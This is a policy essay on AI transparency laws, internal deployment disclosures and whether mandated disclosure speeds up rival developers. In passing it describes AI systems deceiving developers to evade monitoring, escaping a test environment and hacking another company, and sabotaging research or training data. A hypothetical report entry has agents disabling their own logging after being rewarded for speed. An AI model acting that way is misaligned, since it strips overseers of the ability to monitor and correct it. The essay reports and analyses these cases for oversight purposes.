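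To show why this matters, Bowen and colleagues ran two tests on four models. They first measured accuracy on weapons-related chemistry questions mild enough not to trigger refusals. They then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a chemical weapon might make, and counted how often each model complied.

| Model | Accuracy on the chemistry questions | Compliance with dangerous requests |
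|---|---|---|
| o1 | 70–75% | Below 15% |
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Below 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Below 15% |

Reporting only capabilities would make o1 and GPT-4o look equally dangerous, while reporting only refusals would make o1 look as safe as Gemini. Reporting both shows that GPT-4o had dangerous knowledge and would provide it, and that o1's safety depended on its safeguards. o1 would still have the knowledge if a thief took its weights and trained the refusals away.

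These models date from 2024, and the experiment was a demonstration. Bowen and colleagues had no access to models without safeguards, so they used the chemistry score in place of a real "before" measurement. They also chose their cutoffs for concern (60% accuracy and 20% compliance) arbitrarily, and the compliance cutoff seems too generous. If each rewording of a request had a 15% chance of success, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 80% of the time. This supports another of their recommendations, that companies report how well safeguards hold up against people trying to break them.

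None of the state laws requires developers to disclose results on both a model's capabilities and its safeguards. A framework has to cover both capability thresholds and safeguards, which encourages companies to report both, but a summary of "the results" could still leave out either one. A legislature could fix this by adding one line to the list of required disclosures. The addition would probably do little to speed up capabilities, because a rival would learn very little about how to build a better model from a score on weapons chemistry.

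### Incidents, training data and security

Incident reports should tell the government what has gone wrong and whether it is happening more often. The report itself is short: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, and a plain description. The weakness is in what qualifies. All three states define a critical safety incident in the same four ways:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights without authorization, and this results in death or bodily injury
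- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to elicit this

Under these definitions, a foreign intelligence service could copy the weights of the most capable model, and the developer would not have to report it until someone was hurt. If a model broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, as happened in 2026, the incident would probably count only if the model had deceived its developer and the risk of catastrophe had clearly increased. The definitions leave out many of the near misses that regulators in other industries use to prevent accidents. H.R. 8094 would require even less, because companies would have to describe their procedures for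 handling incidents but would not have to report the incidents themselves.

Disclosing training data could help an author find out whether a company trained on her books, or help a researcher find out whether a benchmark's answers leaked into the data and inflated the scores. The amount of compute shows how far a company has scaled up and whether the law covers its model. The state frontier laws don't require developers to disclose either, although a separate California statute, AB 2013, makes developers of generative AI post a summary of their training data.

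The EU collects much more. The Code's transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) sets out documentation that developers must keep current for each model, and they must share the relevant parts with companies that build on it. Under the AI Act, this covers the model's architecture, training methods, data and compute. Most of that is information about methods, so it matters that the full version goes to the AI Office and not to the public. H.R. 8094 would call for a summary of data sources, a broad description of the data's size and composition, and information about compute. Its official title refers to information about algorithms, but none of the eight items on its list covers them.

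Security disclosures help an outsider judge how easily someone could steal a model. Under the state laws, a framework must describe how the company protects unreleased weights from outsiders and its own staff. The public description has to stay general, because details would help someone trying to steal the weights. The description is most useful when read with the results of tests run before safeguards were added, which show what a stolen model could do.

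### Why a release date is the wrong trigger

In New York and Illinois, as in California, a developer must issue a transparency report only when it releases a model to outsiders. Hundreds of its researchers could use a model internally every day for a year without the developer having to issue one.

Some of the danger begins before a model reaches its first customer. A model that does AI research inside a company may have access to the training code, the computing clusters and other models' weights. If it had the wrong goals, or someone had tampered with it, it could distort safety research, plant flaws in code or corrupt the training data of its successor. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) adds the risks of theft and misuse by insiders.

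The gap between internal and public models also seems to be growing. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Axios, November 24), Mills (2026) reported that both companies have unreleased models that are far more powerful than their public ones and have been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, and some thought the companies should stop training new ones.

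Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, so outsiders can't tell how common these views are. But some evidence for the gap is public. An Anthropic mathematician proved the Riemann hypothesis with an unreleased version of Claude, and unreleased models were behind a hack of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The companies' replies don't contradict the report. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases.

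If companies hold back their strongest models for safety reasons, transparency reports will describe only the weaker ones, and the public will know less about the most dangerous systems.

The state laws partly address this. In its framework, a company must explain how it reviews its safeguards before using a model "extensively internally," and how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Every three months, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use. In California, the developer can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree.

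The laws don't say what an assessment must cover, and they don't define "extensively." A summary could comply without saying which models are in use, what they can do, what they are used for or how closely they are monitored. Assessments also concern only catastrophic risk, which is limited to help with weapons, serious crimes without human supervision, and escape from control. That list doesn't include AI that doubles the pace of AI research. When Anthropic concluded in November that it had met its own threshold for accelerated progress, SB 53 may not have required it to tell even the state, unless the company also judged that the acceleration raised one of the listed risks.

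Measure 7.1 of the EU Code is more specific about use. As Charnock and colleagues quote it, a Model Report must describe how the model "has been used and is expected to be used," including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. A regulator could learn from this that a model had written training data for its successor. But according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, the Code builds its full assessment around decisions such as a market release. The regulator may therefore receive the account of internal use only after months of that use, or never if the model stays inside the company. Like the state laws, the measure doesn't specify how much detail is enough.

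### What companies could report about internal models

Charnock and colleagues tried to supply the missing list. They define an internally deployed model as one that performs "privileged tasks" within a lab, meaning tasks that materially shape the company's research, development or infrastructure. These tasks are AI research, machine-learning engineering, generating training data, evaluating models, safety research, and maintaining core systems.

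Earlier writers defined internal deployment as use only by the developer. Charnock and colleagues reject this because the risk depends on what the model does. Under their definition, a chatbot that millions of people use is internally deployed if it also writes code for its successor, while a secret model that only drafts marketing copy is not. They call models that nobody outside the developer can use "unreleased models" and treat them as a related problem. Their definition seems right for oversight of AI research, but a law would need to cover both internally deployed and unreleased models, since a stolen unreleased model is dangerous whatever the developer used it for.

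The table below condenses their 15 example questions, with the benefits and risks they see in disclosure. One question mentions inference, which means running a trained model. RE-Bench tests AI systems on machine-learning research tasks, and SWE-Bench Pro tests them on long software tasks.

| Category | Example questions | Benefits | Risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How are internal models related to public ones? How do they score on RE-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro? What share of the company's inference do they take up? Where do their abilities differ from those of public models? | Indicates likely dangers and the pace of internal progress; helps trace which models shaped later ones | Reveals research strategy or a new training run; may push rivals to speed up; testing takes effort |
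| Usage | What tasks do the models do? Do they run without human steering for seconds, minutes, hours or days? What share of changes to the training pipeline does a human expert review, and how? | Indicates how far an internal accident could spread; identifies high-risk uses | Reveals private workflows and new uses; invites criticism and regulatory attention |
| Safety mitigations | What safeguards are in place? How has the company tried to break them? How do the models score on tests of misalignment and of how well people can monitor them? | Gives outsiders assurance; lets experts find weaknesses | Could help attackers, or a misaligned model, evade the safeguards; exposes weak practice |
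| Governance | Which uses does the company prohibit? What rules and reporting channels do staff have? Which behaviors does it watch for, and what will it do about them? How does it review its practices? Who has access? | Shows whether internal controls are adequate and how few people control the models | Harms reputations; may discourage companies from looking closely; lets them point to weaker rivals as an excuse |

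To address most of these risks, they propose publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators and trusted evaluators. A company could immediately tell an auditor how a new internal model relates to its public ones, then publish this after a short delay. It could report compute as a normalized figure instead of a count of chips. Among safety measures, they distinguish training that shapes a model's behavior from the monitors and filters that catch violations. A company can usually describe the training without exposing a weakness.

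Some of this disclosure already happens voluntarily. Before releasing its Mythos model, Anthropic published benchmark results and disclosed a big jump in the model's hacking ability. It also disclosed that staff using a preview version reported being four times as productive on average, and that it had set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before wide internal use. These examples show that companies can disclose such information and stay in business, but without a requirement they choose which numbers to publish and when.

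Charnock and colleagues would start with four of the questions, which they think offer the most benefit for the least burden:

1. which worrying behaviors the company monitors for, and how it plans to respond
2. broadly, how the internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models
3. what safeguards apply to the internal models
4. what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews, and by what method

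This is a sensible selection. It leaves out the share of compute, which they think could set off a race if competitors saw it rise sharply. The fourth item is probably the most valuable, because an undetected error or act of sabotage in the training pipeline can pass into every later model, and disclosing it reveals almost nothing about how the company trains. The second is riskier, because even a broad statement that an internal model is a step change at AI research would tell competitors that such a model is possible.

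They propose that companies report every 90 days or whenever their internal use changes significantly, whichever comes first. They prefer a separate periodic report to a section in a system card, since a card would cover only the internal work behind the released model. To define a significant change, they cite a proposal that a company report again when something invalidates its safety case (its written argument that a system is safe enough). The length of the report would depend on how much had changed.

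The framework has two weak points, verification and its treatment of racing. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders can't easily check a report about a model they can't use, but argue that companies have only weak incentives to mislead because a written record could later be used against them. That seems optimistic, since a false statement hurts a company only if somebody discovers it. They also warn that evidence of a shift toward internal AI research could make rivals speed up, but then call the overall risk minimal because disclosure improves oversight. Better oversight might make the risk worth taking, but it doesn't make rivals less likely to speed up.

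### Measuring how much of the research AI does

The answers to these questions would not directly show how much of a company's research AI now does, or whether people can keep up with it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, March 2026) proposes metrics for this. Its central concept is the "oversight gap," the difference between how much oversight AI research needs and how much it gets.

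Automation can widen or narrow the gap. It frees researchers' time for checking, and AI agents leave detailed logs that human researchers don't. But agents also produce more work to check, and people who no longer write the code may lose the knowledge they need to spot errors. Suppose a company's agents make 1,000 changes a week that need expert review, and its staff review 600 of them properly. If better agents make 2,000 such changes and the staff, with more free time, properly review 900, the gap grows from 400 to 1,100. If the company reported only the number of reviews, it would seem to be improving.

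Chan and colleagues therefore want several metrics together:

- To see how far automation has gone, a company can track its number of researchers, how it divides its compute, and the share of research spending that goes to capital such as computing hardware.
- To see whether oversight is keeping up, it can track how researchers spend their time, what its AI systems have permission to do, and how often it relies on AI for high-stakes decisions. It can also count the times an AI system subverts the research process and, with more effort, look back at how many errors its reviews missed.
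- To see whether safety work is falling behind, it can compare how much AI speeds up safety researchers and everyone else. Safety may be harder to automate because progress is harder to measure, especially if models hide their misbehavior.

They recommend that governments collect some of these figures in confidence, possibly as totals for the whole industry, so that officials could follow the trend without exposing any one company's figures. But with so few companies at the frontier, totals would give them limited protection. If only two companies contributed, each could subtract its own figure from the total to learn the other's.

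No state law requires any of these metrics, but some companies publish a few anyway. By October 2026, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), Anthropic had reported on staff productivity, the role of AI in development and its ability to oversee and intervene in what its agents do. OpenAI had reported on productivity, the speed of experiments, the use of coding agents, and how often agents succeeded or needed help on tasks of different lengths. Neither company had said what value of these metrics would make it limit automation, so outsiders can track the metrics but can't use them to hold either company to a limit.

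Rivals can read these figures too, but only because the companies chose to publish them. Success rates are also hard to interpret. A rising rate understates the agents' improvement if researchers give them harder work as trust grows, and overstates it if researchers learn to hand over only the tasks agents do well. Success rates also don't show how much of the agents' work a person checked before it went into the next model, which is close to the figure that Charnock and colleagues put on their short list.

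## Which information speeds up capability work

Information speeds up a rival's capability work if disclosing it would let the rival reach a given level of capability sooner than it otherwise would. The size of the effect is the number of days gained. Most of the figures that a company publishes about its internal models wouldn't help a competitor build anything sooner.

How much a disclosure helps a rival depends heavily on what the rival would have known anyway. Developers read papers, hire one another's staff, probe one another's products and run their own experiments, so most secrets don't last long. Suppose a company discloses a trick that cuts the computation needed to train a model by 20%, which lets a rival's computers do 1.25 times as much training. If the rival's effective compute (its hardware, adjusted for better algorithms) grows tenfold a year, the trick saves it log 1.25 ÷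 log 10, or 0.097 of a year, which is about 35 days. If the rival would have found the trick within four months and had no big training run planned before then, it gains close to nothing. A dozen such tricks disclosed at once, none of which it would have found soon, would save it about 14 months.

Companies also keep information secret for reasons other than its effect on capability work, and people often call all of it "sensitive." Instructions for getting past a model's refusals, for example, help people misuse that model but not train a better one. US trade secret law protects information that has economic value because others don't know it, if the owner takes reasonable care to keep it secret. That covers customer lists and prices, which have nothing to do with capability. It doesn't cover an ability that a company has demonstrated in public, though the demonstration may prompt competitors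 to develop the same ability.

Other information is merely embarrassing, such as an admission that staff skipped a promised safety test. A company has a motive to call such information competitively sensitive. Under the definition, a regulator can respond by asking what a rival could do sooner if it knew it.

### Bostrom's information hazards

Much of the vocabulary for this subject comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by their effects. His categories include enemy hazards, which make an adversary more dangerous, competitiveness hazards, which strengthen a competitor, and embarrassment hazards.

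Capability acceleration doesn't fit neatly under any of these categories. A competitiveness hazard harms the company that loses its lead, whereas the worry for the public is that dangerous capabilities will arrive before anyone can handle them. Bostrom's discussion of weapons research comes closer. A country far ahead of its enemies may gain little by inventing the next generation of weapons, because the discoveries leak and both sides move faster toward more destructive wars.

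Nick Bostrom's "Information Hazards" classifies hazards in two ways, and the classification by how information travels is more useful here. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, which may be all the guidance a capable developer needs. An attention hazard comes from drawing attention to the important part of what is already public.

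The attention hazard matters because people usually defend a disclosure by saying the information is already published. The research literature contains thousands of proposed improvements to language models, and many of them fail at large scale. If a leading company listed the ten published techniques it uses, it would save its rivals a great deal of searching, even without revealing a new technique. Bostrom also warned that clumsy suppression can backfire, since an adversary who notices it may infer that the hidden idea is valuable. For example, rivals could tell from a blacked-out paragraph under the heading "Optimizer" where to look.

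### A ranking

Bostrom's paper is a catalogue and makes no attempt to say how common or serious each hazard is. For a competent AI developer some months behind the leader, a rough ranking would look like this:

| Kind of information | What a rival gains | How much it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights | The finished capability, immediately | Very much |
| Algorithms and training recipes | Cheaper or better training for every later model | Very much |
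| Data methods | Better training data, after the work of gathering or generating it | Considerably |
| Scaling measurements | A forecast of what a larger training run would return | Moderately |
| Proof that something is possible | A reason to try, and to keep trying | Anywhere from hardly at all to several months |
| Benchmark scores | Early notice of what an unreleased model can do | A little |
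| Incident descriptions | Mistakes to avoid | A little |
| Governance documents | Ideas for organizing the work | Hardly at all |

Weights rank first because they let a rival skip the whole cost of training. The rival can run the model, adapt it, or train its own model on the outputs (distillation). Microsoft AI (2026) trained MAI-Thinking-1 without distillation but acknowledged that models acquire abilities faster with it. Any company that sells access to its model therefore gives away some capability even if it discloses nothing. But a training recipe may help a nearly level rival more than weights would, since the rival can't learn how to train the next model from the current one's weights.

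Algorithms are also easy to move, because an engineer can remember one and take it to a new employer. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) worry that algorithms could spread even in a slowdown. If companies stop training larger models but keep discovering better algorithms, they accumulate unused improvements that someone could leak or steal.

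Data methods rank slightly lower because a rival that learns them still needs the data. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) mentions "fairly boring work" such as deciding how much code to put in the training mix. A rival could copy that percentage in a minute but might need months to collect or generate code of the same quality.

Scaling measurements, which relate a model's performance to its size, training data and computation, can be very valuable. In 2022 DeepMind showed that developers had been making their models too large and training them on too little text. Using the same computation as for its 280-billion-weight model Gopher, it trained a 70-billion-weight model, Chinchilla, on more than four times as much text, and the smaller model performed better. Anyone who read the paper could apply the finding to their next training run. Much of this science is now public.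 *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues, 2025), from Apple, gives a simple formula for predicting benchmark accuracy from the training budget. Rivals therefore know how to make such forecasts, but they don't have the leading developer's measurements.

The value of knowing that something is possible varies widely. In September 2024 OpenAI previewed o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, and kept most of the method secret. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model, R1, and published its method. Anthropic seems to have benefited more slowly. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a pseudonymous blogger's running thread of notes, points out that the slope of OpenAI's capability trend roughly doubled in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, and that Anthropic's did the same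 only in late 2025. The blogger suspects that the same technique explains both. If so, Anthropic took about a year to get the full benefit of something it knew to be possible, even though a method was public for most of that time.

Rivals learn almost nothing new from benchmark scores for a released model, because they can buy access and run the tests themselves. Scores for an unreleased model give them early proof of what is possible. Incident descriptions mostly concern what a model did, but an account of a spoiled training run could help another developer avoid spoiling its own. Governance documents speed up capability work the least, with the small exception of what Bostrom calls a "template hazard," in which a competitor copies an organization's way of working. For example, a good system for supervising a thousand AI agents would make any laboratory more productive.

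Bommasani and colleagues identified four areas where the public lacks information: how companies acquire data, how they handle safety and security, how they test models before release, and how the models affect the world afterward. Of these, only data acquisition overlaps with the upper half of the table.

### Feedback training and the ChatGPT boom

Risk information is harder to separate from method information when a safety technique also makes products better. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers and mark the better ones, a second model learns to predict their choices, and developers then train the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly.

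Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017, saw it as a first step toward making AI systems do what people want. RLHF also made language models much more useful. In OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT experiments, people preferred answers from a model trained this way with 1.3 billion weights to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November.

Christiano (2023) defended RLHF research in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, arguing that RLHF had so far mattered little to companies' revenue, that training on examples of good answers worked nearly as well, and that someone else would have developed RLHF before long. He also argued that avoiding it would have led people to underestimate what models could do, which risked a more abrupt jump later. He guessed, "wildly" by his own account, that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought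 powerful AI forward by a few days.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, thought this estimate was far too low. He argued that ChatGPT had set off a race between Google and Microsoft and was equivalent to about $10 billion of extra investment in AI capabilities. He also argued that RLHF was nearly the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. Christiano gave more credit to the free and simple chat interface, and thought the public would have noticed how good the models were by the release of GPT-4 at the latest.

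They disagreed less once they compared totals. Habryka guessed that worldwide AI investment in 2023 was $200–500 billion, which made his $10 billion an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that this would bring advanced AI forward by a week or two, and that never releasing ChatGPT would have delayed it by one to four weeks. Habryka still thought this money sped up progress several times more than the same amount of average AI investment, because more of it went directly into building general AI.

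All of these numbers are guesses, and Christiano was judging his own work. They are also estimates of the effect of doing the research and selling a product, rather than the effect of disclosing the research. OpenAI could have built ChatGPT without publishing a paper on RLHF. Its papers showed rivals how to use the method, but ChatGPT's popularity probably did more to speed up the industry, because it proved that the public wanted a chatbot. An estimated 100 million people used ChatGPT in its second month, and rivals learned of this demand without any disclosure rule.

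In a 2023 transparency report, a company could safely have disclosed that it used human feedback, since every competitor already knew about the technique. But the company would still have revealed method information if it had explained how it chose its raters, trained the scoring model or stopped the language model from exploiting flaws in the scoring, even if the explanation appeared under the heading "Safety."

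### Interpretability and the hungry hippos

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside neural networks. Researchers at Anthropic found that transformers, the standard architecture for language models, contain small mechanisms called induction heads. When a word appears again, an induction head retrieves what followed it the first time and predicts the same thing. If "Harry Potter" appears early in a text, the model becomes more likely to predict "Potter" after a later "Harry".

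Dan Fu, Tri Dao and colleagues used this finding in *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022). They were working on state-space models, which carry a running summary of the text instead of comparing every word with every other. These models need less computation to process long texts than transformers do, but they were worse at language. To find out why, the researchers tested them on two toy tasks, one of which was to do what an induction head does. The models did poorly at recalling earlier words and comparing words across the text, so the researchers designed a new layer, H3, to do both. A small model that combined H3 with two ordinary attention layers predicted web text better than a transformer of the same size.

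Interpretability research helped with the design of the H3 architecture. H3 never displaced the transformer, but the influential Mamba architecture of 2023 built on it. However, the finding about induction heads seems to have saved only a little time. The H3 project was already under way, and the finding supplied one of its two diagnostic toy tasks. The other came from older research on memory.

A broader definition of interpretability would include more cases. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, a post on Stanford University's website, credits sustained study of the attention mechanism with "numerous fundamental improvements." The post gives this as a reason to value the field, but people worried about acceleration could cite it too.

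Concern about the hippos paper helped prompt Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan to write *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (2023). They concluded that the answer depends on how much a given result helps make AI safe compared with how much it helps make AI more capable. They recommended showing work that could greatly advance capabilities to a few trusted people first and publishing the rest widely. Nate Soares, another safety researcher, has gone further and proposed closed research networks. One reader commented on Hobbhahn and Chan's essay that interpretability deserves no special caution, and that researchers should hold back only when they have a specific reason to think a result would advance capabilities.

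The reader's rule is better suited to a transparency law because a regulator can examine a specific suspicion, while a company that can withhold anything with "potential" can withhold nearly everything. The rule also separates two kinds of information that companies often report together. The finding that a model internally represents whether the company is testing it is risk information, and the public should have it. The training change that made those representations easier to read might be method information, which a company could reasonably ask to withhold.

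### Should people know what models can do?

Christiano made a bolder case for openness later in 2023, in *Thoughts on Sharing Information About Language Model Capabilities*. He focused mainly on agents, which are language models set up to do long tasks with tools. He favored publishing test tasks, results and accounts of what agents do well and badly. He would even share small improvements in agent design if they were hard to separate from the results.

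That last item is method information, and Christiano accepted that sharing it might attract investment. He thought the benefits were larger. Policymakers and developers need to know what models can do to respond sensibly. If people neglect agents now, the improvements will come later and faster, built on stronger models. And an agent that works through its plans in ordinary language is easier to supervise than an equally capable model that reasons internally.

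The first of these reasons has held up best. The second was stronger in 2023, when few developers had put much effort into agents. Developers now put enormous effort into them, so one more published design tip would make little difference. The third depends on people being able to trust an agent's written reasoning, but OpenAI's chief scientist now expects the main methods of auditing models to get worse as models improve.

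Christiano's argument still applies to test results that require skill to obtain. If an evaluator reports that an agent completed 60% of a set of research tasks, readers need to know roughly how the agent was set up to tell whether the score reflects the model or a poor test. The report could describe the tools and time allowed without including the code.

### OpenAI publishes its training record

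On November 22, 2026, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Companies usually keep this measurement secret. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledged that releasing it would give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand," but he decided that the need for shared safety measures was more urgent. He proposed that developers agree on limits, based partly on loss, that none of them would cross until they had better ways to understand and monitor their models.

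Pretraining is the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. As Raschka explains, one takes the probability that the model gave to each correct token, takes the negative natural logarithm, and averages the results:

loss = −(1/N) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N]

A perfect predictor would score zero. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) lists OpenAI's figures, including about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. A model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. A score of 0.99 means the model gave the right token a geometric average probability of about 37%, and 0.76 means about 47%.

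In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the data, excluding an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Going from GPT-4's loss of 0.91 to 0.76 would take almost seven years at the earlier rate and one year at the later rate.

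The exact ratio may not be reliable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspected a measurement artifact, that OpenAI admits its test data is limited, and that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models split text into tokens. Mowshowitz doubts that an artifact explains the curve, and such a large change in slope probably reflects something real.

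The record gave rivals some useful information. It suggests that pretraining is still worth the investment, which might persuade a company that had moved money into later stages of training to move some back. It also links levels of loss to abilities. Pachocki expects further transformative capabilities at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Davidmanheim (2026) quotes the passage in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*.

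A rival would struggle to do much with this. OpenAI measured loss on its own private code, so other developers can't measure their models on the same scale. Davidmanheim adds that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word, which lowers their loss per token and makes a direct comparison misleading. Loss also doesn't measure what a model learns after pretraining. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

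Most importantly, the record doesn't show how much computation each model took. Raschka would "still love to see" that plot. OpenAI's competitors would want it too, because with both performance and computation figures they could tell whether OpenAI had found better algorithms or bought more chips, and how far their own training fell short. Without the computation figures, the record is closer to proof that such performance is possible than to a measurement of how performance scales with computation.

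Much of that proof was also public already. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw argued that the jump in METR's plot matches what people in the field commonly knew, which was that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that a model from around March 2026 combined two years of research at once. The comment was an objection to METR's analysis, but it is also a good estimate of what an attentive rival would have known without the disclosure. The record probably saved such a rival days at most.

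Anthropic also seems to have found the downside acceptable, since it published its own loss curve twelve days later. Kaplan (2026) observed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that laboratories rarely share this kind of data. Nathan Calvin, whom Mowshowitz quotes, strongly suspects that similar figures were among the evidence that Anthropic had removed in November from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). If he is right, Anthropic withheld this kind of data because it considered it likely to speed up rivals, then published some within a month.

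### Sorting a transparency report

Suppose a company called Larkspur is about to release a model, Finch 3, and has drafted a transparency report without considering how competitors might use it. Each line of the draft appears below with what seems the best way to handle it.

| Line in the draft | Treatment | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Finch 3 works in 40 languages. Users may not use it for surveillance." | Publish | Anyone can learn this on the day of release |
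| "Before safeguards it answered 81% of our virology questions correctly. With safeguards it complied with 2% of dangerous requests." | Publish the scores, but not the questions | The scores don't explain how to build a model; the questions could help someone make a pathogen |
| "Outside testers got past its refusals in nine hours, using these prompts." | Publish the time; give the prompts to the regulator | The prompts help misuse, at least until Larkspur fixes the flaw |
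| "Experts reviewed 31% of changes to the training pipeline." | Publish | This is embarrassing but no help to a rival |
| "Agents tried to switch off their own logging four times." | Publish | This is risk information that other developers also need |
| "They did so because we rewarded speed. We now use this reward formula." | Publish the cause; give the formula to the regulator | The cause is a warning to others; the formula is part of a recipe |
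| "An unreleased successor finishes six in ten of our week-long research tasks." | Summarize: "An internal model has crossed our threshold for AI research." Give the score to the regulator | The score is early proof of possibility |
| "Loss on our private test code fell from 0.78 to 0.71." | Publish | Rivals can't run the same test |
| "Training took 3.2 × 10^27 operations." | Summarize as "between 10^27 and 10^28" | The exact figure, next to the loss, would reveal more about efficiency |
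| "Code made up 34% of the training data. We generated a third of it by the following method." | Summarize the sources; give the percentages and method to the regulator | Both are data methods |
| "A new optimizer cut training compute by 40%." | Regulator only | Even without details, this tells rivals where to search |
| "The safety committee can delay a release. The chief executive overruled it once this year." | Publish | The public can judge how the company is governed, and rivals gain nothing |

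Most of the difficult lines combine an event with an explanation of how Larkspur caused or fixed it. Splitting the sentence usually solves the problem, because outsiders mainly need the event and rivals mainly want the technique. The line about the reward for speed is an exception. The cause it describes is a technical detail, but if Larkspur kept it secret, other companies could repeat a dangerous mistake.

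The line about the unreleased successor is the hardest to place, because even the summary would reveal to competitors that such a model exists. But if the public learned of the model only at release, people would have had no chance to object to months of internal use. Larkspur could tell the regulator immediately and the public a few weeks later, using the short delay that Charnock and colleagues suggest for a less sensitive fact about internal models.

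The restriction on regulator-only entries should also expire. Once competitors have developed a similar optimizer themselves, disclosing Larkspur's no longer speeds up capability work, and researchers could use the details to check what the company told the regulator.

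## Does mandated disclosure speed up the frontier? The argument and its premises

Sorting a report line by line, as Larkspur did, reduces what rivals learn from it, but some method information will probably still get through. The argument that this does harm has five premises:

1. The documents that a mandate produces contain capability-accelerating information.
2. Rivals would not soon have that information anyway.
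3. Rivals can use it.
4. Their use of it advances the frontier and does not merely help followers catch up.
5. Faster progress is worse on balance.

All five premises have to hold for the same piece of information. A training recipe might be secret and useful, for example, but help only a company in fourth place. If each premise had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be about 17%.

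The argument also leaves out the benefits of disclosure. Even if it is sound, a law that makes frontier capabilities arrive a week earlier could be worth having if it lets a government learn of a dangerous model in time to act.

### What the documents contain

The best evidence that safety documents can help rivals is the material that Anthropic made METR cut from its November assessment. Anthropic also had commercial reasons to keep that material secret, but its worry about acceleration is believable, because a good account of how fast a company is improving tends to include measurements a competitor would want.

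But no law required that assessment. The American state laws require almost no information about methods, and in Europe the detailed information goes to regulators, so the premise seems false for most of the information that current laws make public. It is more plausible for proposed reports on internal models, which might reveal that a company has made a large advance in AI research.

Nor is a mandate to blame for what companies publish anyway, as OpenAI and Anthropic did with their loss curves.

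The premise could become true by accident. If a company can be fined for an incomplete risk summary but not for an overlong one, its lawyers may let the engineers explain how they fixed a problem, even though the law requires the company to disclose only whether they fixed it.

### How soon rivals would know anyway

Competitors have several other ways to learn a company's methods. Among American companies, the fastest is probably hiring each other's researchers. California law voids most agreements that bar employees from joining a competitor, so a researcher can leave one San Francisco laboratory on Friday and start at another on Monday. Trade secret law forbids her to use her old employer's secrets, but nobody can easily check whether she steers her new colleagues away from ideas that failed there. That knowledge saves a lot of time, and companies rarely publish it.

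Theft can provide the exact code, and someone who can steal a developer's files has no use for a transparency report that summarizes them. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

Rivals also make the same discoveries themselves. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. In AI, DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 on January 20, 2025, the same day that another Chinese company, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi k1.5, and the two companies described similar training methods. Both already knew from OpenAI's o1 that such a model was possible, which made the search much easier.

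On the other side, some knowledge spreads slowly even when nobody hides it. Anthropic's apparently slow adoption of reasoning training is one example. A secret that nobody thinks to look for may last longer still. (Estimates of how many algorithms would leak anyway matter most to proposals for publishing nearly all AI research.)

A simple model shows how the timing works. Suppose a follower would have a usable version of some method after *r* months without disclosure. With disclosure, the leading company publishes the method after a delay of *d* months, and the follower takes another *a* months to absorb it. The follower then gets the method earlier by

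gain = max(0, r − d − a)

If *r* = 9 and *a* = 3, which are invented numbers, the follower gains six months when the company publishes at once and nothing when it waits six months. But nobody knows *r* in advance, so a six-month delay may not remove the whole gain. The last column below keeps the average at nine months but makes *r* equally likely to be 3 or 15.

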